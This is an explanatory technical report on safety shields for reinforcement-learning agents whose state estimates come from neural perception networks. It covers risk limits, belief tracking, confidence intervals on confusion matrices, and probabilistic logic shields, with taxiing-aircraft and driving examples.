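# Shielding reinforcement learners that rely on uncertain neural perception

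## What a shield does and why it needs to know the state

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Nothing in this process prevents it from trying harmful actions. A shield is a component between the agent and its environment that restricts or reweights the agent's actions so that a safety specification holds. Engineers first tried shields in computer games and have since applied them to robots and self-driving cars. Most shields rest on the assumption that the true state of the world is known. In many machines, however, a neural network has to estimate that state from camera images, and its estimates are sometimes wrong.

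### The model behind a shield

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and probabilities T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a high expected reward.

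The designer specifies safety separately from reward, by marking some states as unsafe (a collision, say) and requiring that the probability of reaching one within H steps stay below some limit. The horizon H is finite because, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an event with a tiny probability at every step will eventually happen with probability one, so almost any risk would violate the specification over an endless run. H might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

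The earliest shields for reinforcement learning did not use probabilities. They treated the environment as an opponent and allowed an action only if the agent could stay safe afterwards whatever the opponent did. When such actions exist, the safety guarantee is absolute, but a drone flying between buildings in gusty wind may have none, or none that lets it deliver its package. This report therefore focuses on probabilistic shields, which tolerate a small risk.

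A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. A post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is too risky. This kind is easier to add, but it can interfere with learning because the shield may execute a different action from the one the agent proposed, and the reward must then be credited to the executed action. Either kind can work during training, while the agent is still exploring, and stay in place after deployment.

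Shielding does not have to reduce performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that wind would push it off course. They used shields that looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0, 3 or 5%. The agents allowed a 3% or 5% risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the zero-risk agent, whose shield forced it to take a long detour around the buildings.

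### Absolute and relative limits

Suppose for now that the state is known exactly. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the term perfect-perception shield for any map from true states to sets of allowed actions, however one computes it. The version that matters most here starts from a quantity r(s, k), the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from s that any policy can achieve. It equals 1 if s is already unsafe. Otherwise r(s, 0) = 0, and for larger k

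r(s, k) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · r(s′, k−1),

where the sum runs over all successors s′. A computer can fill in this table from k = 0 upwards, in time proportional to the horizon. The risk of a single action is then

risk(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · r(s′, n),

with n the shield's lookahead, and the shield allows a in s exactly when risk(s, a) ≤ λ. The minimum inside r deserves attention. It assumes that after this one action the agent will behave as safely as anybody could. The agent is under no obligation to do so.

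Other methods produce the same kind of map. Scarbro and Mangal use one that starts with a set C of states in which the system can remain with high probability. It allows an action if the next state will be in C with probability at least γ.

The limit λ is absolute, meaning it is the same number in every state. Many earlier probabilistic shields used a relative limit, which allowed any action whose risk was close enough to that of the safest action available. The difference matters when every available action is risky. If a state's three possible actions carry risks of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90, a relative shield with a margin of 0.1 allows the first two, while an absolute shield with λ = 0.1 allows none, so the agent is stuck.

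Both kinds of limit have drawbacks, and the choice between them depends on what the machine can do when no action is permitted. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) argue for an absolute limit in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They reason that a relative limit gives no overall guarantee, because even the safest action in a state may be very unsafe, whereas a system that can abort or return to manual control can treat a shield that permits no action as a warning. Current software tends to combine the two limits. The tool that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* applies an absolute limit and, if no action meets it, falls back on the least unsafe ones. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do much the same but let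 the fallback include actions within a margin of the safest. These fallbacks ensure that the agent always has a move, but they remove the absolute limit in the states where it is most needed.

An agent can get stuck even if it knows the state perfectly and has always obeyed the shield. For example, with λ = 0.1, an action might lead with probability 0.99 to a state whose lowest achievable risk is 0.101, and with probability 0.01 to a safe state. The action's risk is 0.99 × 0.101, or just under 0.1, so the shield allows it. The agent then has a 99% chance of reaching a state where every action exceeds the limit. Scarbro and colleagues construct a family of such cases in which the probability of getting stuck approaches one. No general bound on this probability is possible, though for a particular system a longer lookahead or a different λ may make the states where the agent gets stuck unreachable.

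### What exact perception guarantees

For absolute shields, Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on whole runs. If the initial state has an allowed action, and no run that obeys the shield can ever get stuck, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^H.

An action's risk includes the full probability that the next state is unsafe. An allowed action has risk at most λ, so it leads to an unsafe next state with probability at most λ. By the assumption about getting stuck, every safe next state also has an allowed action. The run therefore stays safe at each step with probability at least 1 − λ, and for H steps with probability at least (1 − λ)^H.

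With λ = 0.1 and H = 20, (0.9)^20 is about 0.12, so the bound on the probability of disaster is about 0.88. A designer who set the limit at 10% risk and hoped for about 10% over the whole run has a guarantee that permits failure in about seven runs out of eight. Lowering the 20-step bound to 0.1 requires a λ of about 0.005, and a limit that strict leaves many more states without an allowed action.

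The bound is tight, because some systems attain it. Suppose a state has two actions, one perfectly safe and one that leads to disaster with probability λ and otherwise returns to the same state. At every step, the shield calculates the risk of taking the risky action now and the safe one ever after. That risk is λ, so the shield allows the risky action, and an agent can take it twenty times in a row. A longer lookahead changes nothing, because the safe action is always available for the later steps, and this is why the lookahead n does not appear in the bound. The figure of 0.88 is an upper bound over all the policies the shield permits, and a sensible policy may do far better, but a shield is meant to provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy being sensible.

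The obvious fix is to track how much risk the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues consider this but decide against it, because such a rule blocks actions because of past risks even when those risks did no harm. Their objection has some merit, since a drone that has squeezed through a gap unharmed is in no worse a position than one that never tried. But the specification covers the whole run, judged from the start, so every risk the shield permits counts.

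A shield is safe if the outcome meets the specification whatever the agent proposes, and maximally permissive if it never interferes with a policy that was already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shield can be both when the specification allows no risk. Once the specification tolerates some risk, there are MDPs for which no shield is both, even if the shield remembers the full history.

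In their counterexample, the first step sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability, and in each state the agent can choose between safety and certain disaster. The overall probability of disaster may be at most 0.5. A policy that chooses disaster in only one of the states meets this limit, whichever state it is. A maximally permissive shield must therefore allow disaster in both states, but this also allows a policy that chooses disaster in both and so fails every time. The shield can't rule out that policy because it observes a single run, while the limit applies across all possible runs.

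A shield can still be safe and allow so much that any further permission would break the limit. Heck and colleagues work toward such a shield by starting with one that allows only the safest actions and adding permissions one at a time. Each permission applies to a particular history, and they recheck the total risk after every addition. On a power-management benchmark with an overall risk limit of 0.01, a reward-seeking agent failed with probability 0.479 without a shield. A relative shield allowed all of the agent's actions, so this probability did not change. The new shield, built up while the agent was running, reduced it to 0.010 and still allowed 79% of the agent's choices. The gain was small for an agent that acted at random on a drone-delivery benchmark, where the new shield was hardly more permissive than the zero-risk shield.

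Other work achieves a similar effect by including a record of risk in the state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this to obtain formal guarantees that earlier probabilistic shields lacked. *ProSh* (2025) does it without a model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of risk. Its theory also focuses on deterministic environments.

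The weakness of the bound can therefore be fixed, though the fix takes more memory and makes the shield less permissive. It still assumes that the state is known, because Heck and colleagues use histories of true states in a fully known MDP. If some of the recorded states are wrong, the risk calculated from them is wrong too, and the shield may allow actions that the true history would not justify.

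### An aircraft on a taxiway

A standard test case in this literature is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. A neural network, called the perception network, estimates two quantities from each image: the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between its nose and the centreline. Scarbro and colleagues use a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of the aircraft. In their version, the cross-track error takes five values (on the line, left, right, far left, far right) and the heading error takes three, which makes 15 states. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. At each step the controller commands it to go straight, left or right, and it keeps rolling forward whatever the command. It carries out the command with probability 0.9 and each of the other two actions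 with probability 0.05, to allow for wind and faulty actuators.

Suppose the aircraft is at the far left, pointing straight ahead, and the network reports the correct heading but places the aircraft at the far right. The agent proposes a left turn. The published transition table gives the following outcomes for that command.

| What the aircraft does | Probability | From the far right (the report) | From the far left (the truth) |
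|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left | 0.90 | Moves in towards the centreline | Leaves the taxiway |
| Goes straight | 0.05 | Stays at the far right | Stays at the far left |
| Turns right | 0.05 | Leaves the taxiway | Moves in towards the centreline |

From the far right, turning left is the natural correction. According to the table, the lowest achievable risk over the turn and five further steps is about 0.13, so a shield with λ = 0.2 allows it. From the far left, the same command fails immediately with probability 0.9. The shield's arithmetic is correct, and the shield would have blocked the turn if it had received the true state.

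The bound 1 − (1 − λ)^H therefore does not carry over to an aircraft of this kind, as Scarbro and colleagues say of their own experiments. The proof requires each executed action to have risk at most λ in the aircraft's true state, but the shield has checked the risk only in the state the network estimated. Pranger and Könighofer's software requires the user to provide a function that turns each observation into a state of the model. In a grid world, that function can simply read the agent's coordinates. For the aircraft, it is a neural network, and every guarantee that follows assumes its output is correct. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a shield can keep the system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

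### Belief in place of a known state

A setting in which the agent receives only imperfect evidence about the state is partially observable, and the corresponding model, a partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP, adds one ingredient to the MDP. This is the observation model Z(o|s), the probability that the perception network outputs o when the true state is s. The agent can then keep a belief b, a probability distribution over the true states given all actions and observations so far. After action a and output o, the ordinary Bayes update gives the new belief

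b′(s′) = Z(o|s′) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / N,

where the sum runs over the previous states s. It first pushes the old belief through the dynamics, then weights each state by how well it explains the output. N is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one.

This helps on the taxiway. Suppose that, before the misleading image arrives, the earlier images and the dynamics give a probability of 0.9 to far left and 0.1 to far right, and that the network outputs "far right" for 90% of far-right images and 5% of far-left ones. When it outputs "far right" for the misleading image, the updated weights are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for far right and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for far left, so the belief is two-thirds far right and one-third far left. The misreading shifts the belief towards the wrong side, but a one-in-three chance of being at the far left is still enough reason to block the left turn. A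 shield that used only the network's latest output would not account for that chance.

However, the calculation depends on the 5% error rate. If the network actually mistakes far left for far right in 10% of images, the two weights are equal and the correct belief is one-half for each state. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal that the error rate is wrong. Someone has to estimate that rate from a finite set of images whose true states are known.

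## Modelling the errors of a neural perception system

A shield needs the observation model Z(o|s) to track a belief. Nobody can derive this model from first principles, because the same position on a taxiway looks different at noon, at dusk and in the rain, and no formula gives the probability of each possible image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) avoids the need for such a formula by treating the camera and the perception network as a single component. Z(o|s) then requires only how often this component produces each output o in each true state s.

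If a test set contains n images known to show state s, and the network outputs o for k of them, the estimate of Z(o|s) is k/n. Developers routinely collect these counts in a table called a confusion matrix, so the data often exist already. The method does not need the network's weights, and the size of the table depends on the number of states and outputs, not on the size of the network or its images.

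Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, the 24-layer perception network in an experimental taxiing system from Boeing, using 11,108 images. They divided the heading error into three categories, labelled 0, 1 and 2, and obtained the counts below, each shown with its share of the row total.

| True heading | Images | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,035 | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
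| 1 | 2,101 | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0.000) |
| 2 | 1,972 | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

TaxiNet's overall accuracy here is 70%, but it recognises heading 1 96% of the time and heading 2 barely half the time. A shield needs these separate rates because some confusions are harmless and others send the aircraft off the taxiway. Replacing the camera and network with these rates makes the whole system small enough for standard software to calculate the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway.

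The estimates carry over to deployment only if the test images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet. A change of lighting can break this assumption. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet classified 964 bright images of one state correctly and mistook 44 for a state with a different heading. In the dark, it classified 499 images of the same state correctly and made that mistake on 621. This deployment shift changes Z(o|s) itself, and testing on more bright images would not reveal it.

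### Why a classifier's probabilities depend on its training data

Many networks output Pr(s|o), the probability of each state given what the camera saw. This looks similar to Z(o|s), the probability of an observation given the state, but it also depends on how common each state is.

When the TaxiNet network outputs heading 0, it is right for 4,748 of 5,583 images, or 85%. This is partly because 63% of all the images in the dataset have heading 0. If the three headings were equally common, that output would be right only 62% of the time at the same error rates.

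The effect can also make a network underestimate danger. Suppose a network classifies images as safe or dangerous, and 10% of its training images were dangerous. For a new image, it reports a 0.3 probability of danger. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after seeing an image equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the image is in a dangerous state than in a safe one. The prior odds in training were 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the reported odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.86. If half the states in deployment are dangerous, the prior odds are 1 and the odds after seeing the image are about 3.86. The correct probability of danger is 3.86/4.86, or about 0.79.

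The network in this example may be perfectly calibrated on its training data, meaning that, for instance, 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. But calibration holds only for a particular mix of states, and a shield changes that mix by steering the agent away from some states. This closed-loop shift does not change the rows of a confusion matrix, provided that the distribution of images for each state stays the same.

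### Using the classifier's output to update a belief

A confusion matrix treats an image that the network classifies with 51% confidence exactly like one it classifies with 99% confidence. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, keep this information by putting the classifier's probabilities directly into the belief update. If x is the image and f(s′|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to state s′, the new belief is

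b′(s′) = f(s′|x) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / N.

This is the ordinary Bayes update with f in place of the observation model. To justify the substitution, they use Bayes' rule to write the probability of the image as

Pr(x|s) = Pr(s|x) · Pr(x) / Pr(s).

Pr(x) is the same for every state, so the normalising constant N absorbs it. N can also absorb Pr(s) only if all states are equally likely, which Schäfers and colleagues assume.

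They prove that their update matches the standard one if the classifier is exact. The proof uses the uniform assumption, so "exact" must mean exact for a balanced mix of states. In the danger example, if the belief before the image gives equal probability to safe and dangerous, the update returns a 0.3 probability of danger, but the correct value is 0.79. To correct this, each of the classifier's probabilities can be divided by that state's frequency in the training data. This gives 0.3/0.1 = 3 for danger and 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for safety, which normalise to 0.79 and 0.21.

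Schäfers and colleagues also defend the uniform assumption by treating the old belief and the classifier's output as two opinions, which the update multiplies together. But the classifier's output already reflects the frequencies in its training set. Unless that set was balanced or someone has corrected for the imbalance, the update multiplies the belief by an irrelevant second prior.

The method can also handle sensors other than cameras. In one of their examples, a self-driving car approaching an intersection uses a camera to identify the colour of the traffic light and a microphone to detect an ambulance siren. They assume that the observation model factorises, meaning that the image depends only on the visual part of the state (the colour of the light) and that the image and the sound are independent given the state. The update then multiplies the classifier's probability for the colour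 by the probability of the sound.

They argue that if the assumption is false, the agent merely ignores some of the information in the images, so its policy is still valid but may earn less reward. This is less reassuring for a shield. If the flashing lights of an ambulance made a red traffic light harder to recognise, the belief about the traffic light would be least reliable when an ambulance was coming. The update also treats every image as independent evidence, although a waiting car may misread ten nearly identical images in the same way.

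### Correcting and discounting uncertain predictions

A network's stated probabilities often fail to match its accuracy even when the mix of states has not changed. A common correction is temperature scaling. The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each state, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant τ:

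f(s|x) = exp(score(s)/τ) / Σ exp(score(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over all states j. Developers fit τ after training, using labelled images. A value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme and a value below 1 makes them more extreme, but the ranking of the states never changes. Schäfers and colleagues found best values of 1.222, 0.984 and 0.961 for their three classifiers. With two states, a τ of 1.222 would reduce a stated probability of 0.90 to about 0.86. One constant can correct a general tendency towards overconfidence, but it can't correct overconfidence that affects only certain states or images. Nor can it correct for training frequencies, which requires a different adjustment to each state's score.

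Schäfers and colleagues therefore add a second safeguard, which gives a prediction less influence when the network's estimated uncertainty is high. They compare three measures of uncertainty. Two come from the classifier's probabilities: one minus the highest probability, and the entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more spread out. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

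The threshold method discards any prediction whose uncertainty score u, which ranges from 0 to 1, exceeds a chosen limit, usually 0.1, and replaces it with equal probabilities for all states. The belief then depends only on the dynamics and the other sensors. The weighting method instead reduces the prediction's influence gradually. It gives the prediction a weight of 1 − u and equal probabilities a weight of u, and discards the prediction entirely once u reaches 0.5. With two states and u = 0.2, for example, a predicted probability of 0.90 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

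They tested the approach on the intersection and on two grid worlds. In one grid world, FlowerGrid, each cell shows the agent a photograph of a different kind of flower, and the agent has to pick the right flower, avoid poisonous ones and reach a goal. The basic method, without discounting, earned an average reward of 56.6, close to the 57.8 that the same planner earned with perfect recognition. A planner that treated the classifier's latest output as its whole belief earned 45.1, and one that ignored the images earned 24.3. Remembering earlier images and actions clearly helped in FlowerGrid, where the classifier was least accurate. It did not help at the intersection, where the planner that used only the latest output did slightly better (−3.41 against −3.57).

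The robustness tests replaced a growing share of the images with corrupted versions. Some had enough random black and white pixels to reduce the classifier's accuracy to about 40%, and others were pure noise. The new methods lost reward more slowly than the alternatives, and the threshold method outperformed the planner without images in every experiment. However, the images used for planning contained the same share of corruption as the test images, an advantage that a machine would not have the first time its lens got dirty.

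Discounting uncertain predictions did not always help. With heavy noise, stricter thresholds improved results at the intersection but worsened them in FlowerGrid, where using every prediction worked best. Schäfers and colleagues suggest that even a poor prediction in FlowerGrid narrowed 25 kinds of flower down to a few. A more serious weakness appeared at the intersection, where the classifier was often confident and wrong about noisy images, so the uncertainty measures did not flag them and performance fell further than in the other environments. All these results measure reward. A safety guarantee needs a limit on how wrong the belief can be, and none of the corrections provides one.

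### Confidence intervals for the error rates

One way to obtain a limit is to return to the confusion matrix and replace each estimate with an interval. Scarbro and Mangal use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which rely on the exact probabilities of the possible counts. Suppose the network outputs o for k of n images of state s, and the interval may miss the true rate with probability at most e. Its upper end is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would have probability e/2. Its lower end is the rate at which a count of k or more would have probability e/2. In terms of the beta distribution, a standard distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1, the ends are

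Z⁻(o|s) = the e/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1),

Z⁺(o|s) = the 1 − e/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

When k = 0, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to 1 − (e/2)^(1/n).

A shield needs all the intervals to contain their true values at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual miss probabilities. Dividing δ equally among the entries therefore gives confidence of at least 1 − δ in the whole table.

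Scarbro and Mangal's model of the taxiing aircraft has 16 states and 16 outputs, and so 256 entries. With a total error δ of 5%, each entry gets e = 0.05/256. Suppose the engineers have 100 images of each state, and in one state the network never produces a particular wrong output. The upper limit on the probability of that confusion is

1 − (0.05/512)^(1/100) ≈ 0.088.

A mistake that nobody has seen in 100 images may therefore still happen up to 8.8% of the time.

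In the taxiway example from the previous section, the belief before the misleading image was 0.9 for far left and 0.1 for far right, and the network output "far right" for 90% of far-right images. If it never output "far right" in 100 test images from the far left, the estimated rate of this error is zero. Updating the belief with that estimate reduces the probability of far left to 0, so the shield allows the left turn that takes the aircraft off the taxiway. If the true rate is 8.8%, however, the weights are 0.9 × 0.088 = 0.079 for far left and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for far right, so the probability of far left is 0.47. The data are consistent with any probability of far left from 0 to 0.47, and a cautious shield has to account for the whole range. Belief-tracking shields also have to solve the separate problem of carrying such ranges through many updates.

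Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than some alternatives. Scarbro and Mangal accept this because the popular Wilson interval can miss the true rate more often than it should, especially for rates near 0 or 1, which include those of rare but dangerous confusions. They also note that the union bound is pessimistic because it ignores the dependence between entries in the same row, and that the limits would be tighter if the entries' errors were independent. For a count of zero, however, independence would lower the limit in the example only from 8.82% to 8.80%. More data would lower it much further, to about 0.9% with 1,000 images per state. Reaching 0.1% takes about 9,200 images per state, or nearly 150,000 in all.

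The confidence 1 − δ refers to the random choice of test images and assumes that these images come from the same conditions as deployment. Collecting more images under the old conditions does not support that assumption. Whether the old intervals still apply in a new environment can be checked with labelled data from it, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) computes the probability that they do.

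### Variation inside a cell

Even under unchanged conditions, an interval can be wrong because a state in the model usually covers a range of real states. "Far left" includes many positions, and the network may be more accurate in some than in others. A Clopper–Pearson interval describes the average error rate over the test images for that state, so an agent that spends its time in the positions where the network does worst will encounter a higher error rate.

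*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies automatic emergency braking with a perception network whose probability of detecting an obstacle depends on distance. In the simplest test, this probability is 1/(1 + exp(0.1(x − 35))), where x is the distance in metres. It rises from 0.38 at 40 metres to 0.62 at 30 metres. If one detection probability is estimated for a single cell covering this range, and the test images are spread evenly over it, a large dataset gives a narrow confidence interval around 0.50. That interval is too optimistic for a car that has just entered the cell at 40 metres, where the probability is 0.38.

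Their solution is to divide the distances into cells, calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for each, and then widen the intervals. To decide how much, they fit a logistic regression to the whole dataset, which gives a smooth curve that predicts the probability of detection from the distance. They then extend each cell's interval at both ends by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that cell. In the example, the difference is 0.24, so an interval around 0.50 becomes roughly 0.26 to 0.74, which covers the true range but is about twice as wide.

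Smaller cells contain fewer images, so their Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider, and analysing the model takes more computation. Larger cells contain more images, but their intervals need more widening.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a model built from the widened intervals gives a range that contains the system's true probability of safety. The proof assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much within each cell as the true detection probability does. They report that this assumption largely held in their case studies but leave the theory to future work. If detection suddenly failed at one distance, for example because of glare, a smooth curve could miss the failure.

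They then tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11. To estimate the detection rates, they drove towards a parked car 500 times at 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 observations. They also ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which puts the true collision probability between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence.

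The range predicted from the widened intervals included the true probability of safety at every cell size tested. Without widening, the range included it only for small cells. Models that used point estimates instead of intervals were wrong at every cell size. Confidence intervals taken directly from the logistic regression also failed for small cells, although they had worked almost perfectly in the simpler test, where the true detection probability followed exactly the kind of curve that the regression assumes. However, the widened intervals can make the predicted ranges very broad when the cells are large.

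The comparison is encouraging because the data came from slow driving and the predictions concerned fast driving. However, the Clopper–Pearson intervals may be narrower than the data justify, because they treat all 181,000 observations as independent. The observations came from 500 drives, or about 360 per drive, and consecutive images are very similar.

### Treating the network as a known function

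Another approach is to analyse the network itself, rather than estimate its behaviour from examples as all the methods so far do. In *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) develop a model called a neuro-symbolic POMDP, in which the network is a known function from the true state to an output. The same state always produces the same output, so Z(o|s) is either 0 or 1 and there are no error rates to estimate.

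The main example is a car looking for a parking space in a square area divided into 16 cells. A small network receives the car's exact coordinates and outputs one of the cells. Software can find all the coordinates that lead to each output by working backwards through the network's layers. These coordinates form 62 polygons. Some of the polygons' boundaries differ from those of the real cells because the network makes mistakes, but the planner has the exact boundaries. When the network outputs a cell, the belief update moves the old belief according to the car's dynamics and keeps only the parts that lie in the polygons for that output. The network's mistakes therefore do not make the belief wrong.

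To achieve this precision, the planner needs the network's weights. The layers must be piecewise linear, or have a piecewise linear approximation, so that the regions have flat sides, and the dynamics must keep those sides flat. Yan and colleagues applied the method to a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions by climbing or descending, but they note that it would not work for the version that uses turns, because the nonlinear motion would bend the sides.

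The networks in their experiments were also tiny. The parking networks had 14 or 15 neurons in a single hidden layer, and the aircraft system used nine networks with 16 neurons each. Computing a plan took from about half a minute for the simplest parking problem to 40 minutes for the slowest aircraft problem. The plans maximise a reward that penalises collisions, but they do not enforce a limit on risk.

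The greatest obstacle to using this approach with a camera is the network's input. The parking network receives two coordinates, which are part of the modelled state. TaxiNet receives colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, which depend on the light, the weather and the condition of the lens as well as the aircraft's position. To treat TaxiNet as a known function of the state, engineers would have to include all these influences in the state and supply an exact formula for the resulting image. Without that formula, they may not know how often the camera will take an image that the network misreads, even if they know every weight in the network.

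## Probabilistic logic shields

Safety rules, such as not accelerating towards an obstacle, are often much easier to write down than a full model of the environment, which would need the probability of every traffic situation that might follow. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, designed a shield that needs only the rules and a perception network. The network outputs the probability of an obstacle. The shield uses the rules to turn this into a probability that each action is safe, then shifts the agent's choices towards the safer actions. It needs neither the transition probabilities T nor the observation model Z(o|s), and it keeps no belief, but it treats the network's probabilities as correct.

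### From an image to a safer policy

The method combines two neural networks with a short program. The policy network takes an image and outputs π(a|s), the probability of choosing each action. The perception network takes the same image and outputs the probability of each safety-relevant fact, such as "obstacle in front". The program contains these facts and the safety rules. It is written in ProbLog, a version of the logic programming language Prolog in which facts and rules can have probabilities. In the formulas below, s is the networks' input, usually an image, not the true state.

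In ProbLog, a possible world assigns true or false to every fact, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of these assignments. The probability of being safe is the total probability of all worlds in which the rules do not imply a crash.

In Yang and colleagues' main example, a car approaches a red light with another vehicle to its right. The perception network outputs a probability of 0.8 for an obstacle in front, 0.2 for one on the left and 0.5 for one on the right. Under the example's three crash rules, accelerating towards an obstacle in front causes a crash with probability 0.9, and turning towards an obstacle on either side causes one with probability 0.4. The probability of a crash after accelerating is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so P(safe|s, accelerate) = 0.28.

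The shield then calculates the average safety of the base policy and reweights each action:

P_π(safe|s) = Σ π(a|s) · P(safe|s, a),

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) · π(a|s) / P_π(safe|s).

| Action | Base policy π | P(safe) | Shielded policy π⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.169 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.236 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.169 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.155 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.270 |

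AIhub's summary of the method, *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), calculates the base policy's average safety as 0.592. The shield raises the probability of actions safer than this average and lowers the probability of the others. The result is the same as if the agent drew an action, simulated its outcome with the program, and started again after every simulated crash.

By the program's estimate, the shield reduces the probability of a crash from 0.41 to 0.24, while always braking would reduce it to zero. Gaps in the rules also limit the shield. The program assigns doing nothing a crash probability of zero because no crash rule mentions it, although a car that does nothing may keep rolling towards the red light.

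### Training through the shield

The number of possible worlds doubles with every added fact, so listing them all at each step would soon become too slow. The software instead compiles the program once into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications whose inputs are the probabilities. In one small example from Yang and colleagues, the agent stays put with probability 0.2, moves left with probability 0.6 and moves right with probability 0.2. There is a ghost on the left with probability 0.8 and one on the right with probability 0.1. The circuit calculates

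P_π(safe) = 0.2 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.5.

Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size. The circuit is also differentiable, so a learning algorithm can calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the policy's safety.

A shield that simply rejects actions provides no such derivatives. The agent may then keep updating its base policy as if that policy alone had chosen the executed actions, which can lead it to a poor policy even if the shield's safety information is perfect. Yang and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training the shielded policy directly. They use a policy gradient method, which adjusts a network's parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The direction of the update is the average, over many runs, of

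Σ Ψ_t · ∇ log π⁺(a_t|s_t),

where the sum runs over the time steps t, Ψ_t estimates the reward that followed the action, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy network's parameters.

The shielded policy still takes unsafe actions now and then, and this update makes them more likely if they earn a high reward. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe|s). It is zero for a policy that the program considers completely safe and grows without limit as the safety approaches zero. With a weight w on the safety loss, the update becomes the average of

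Σ [Ψ_t · ∇ log π⁺(a_t|s_t) + w · ∇ log P_π⁺(safe|s_t)].

Because the program calculates the safety of every available action, the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

The derivatives can also flow back into the perception network, where the safety loss could do harm. In the ghost example, the derivative of P_π(safe) with respect to the probability of a ghost on the left is −0.6. An update that increased P_π(safe) would therefore lower this probability whether or not there was a ghost, and the perception network would gradually learn to miss dangers. This could not happen in Yang and colleagues' experiments, because they trained the perception networks beforehand and then froze them.

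### How far the guarantee reaches

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the base policy for every input. To see why, let X be the value of P(safe|s, a) for an action drawn from the base policy. The safety of the shielded policy is the average of X² divided by the average of X, which can be rewritten as

P_π⁺(safe|s) = P_π(safe|s) + Var(X) / P_π(safe|s).

The variance of X is never negative, so the shield never reduces this measure of safety. The size of the improvement depends on how much safety varies among the actions the base policy is likely to choose. If the policy strongly prefers one dangerous action, the variance is small and the shield changes little.

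Suppose that the base policy in the driving example accelerates with probability 0.99 and brakes with probability 0.01. The shielded policy accelerates with probability

0.99 × 0.28 / (0.99 × 0.28 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.965.

The probability of a crash falls only from 0.713 to 0.695, even though a perfectly safe action is available. A shield with an absolute limit of λ = 0.1 would have blocked the acceleration. The safety loss pushes the agent towards braking during training, but it competes with the reward, and nothing limits the number of crashes in the meantime.

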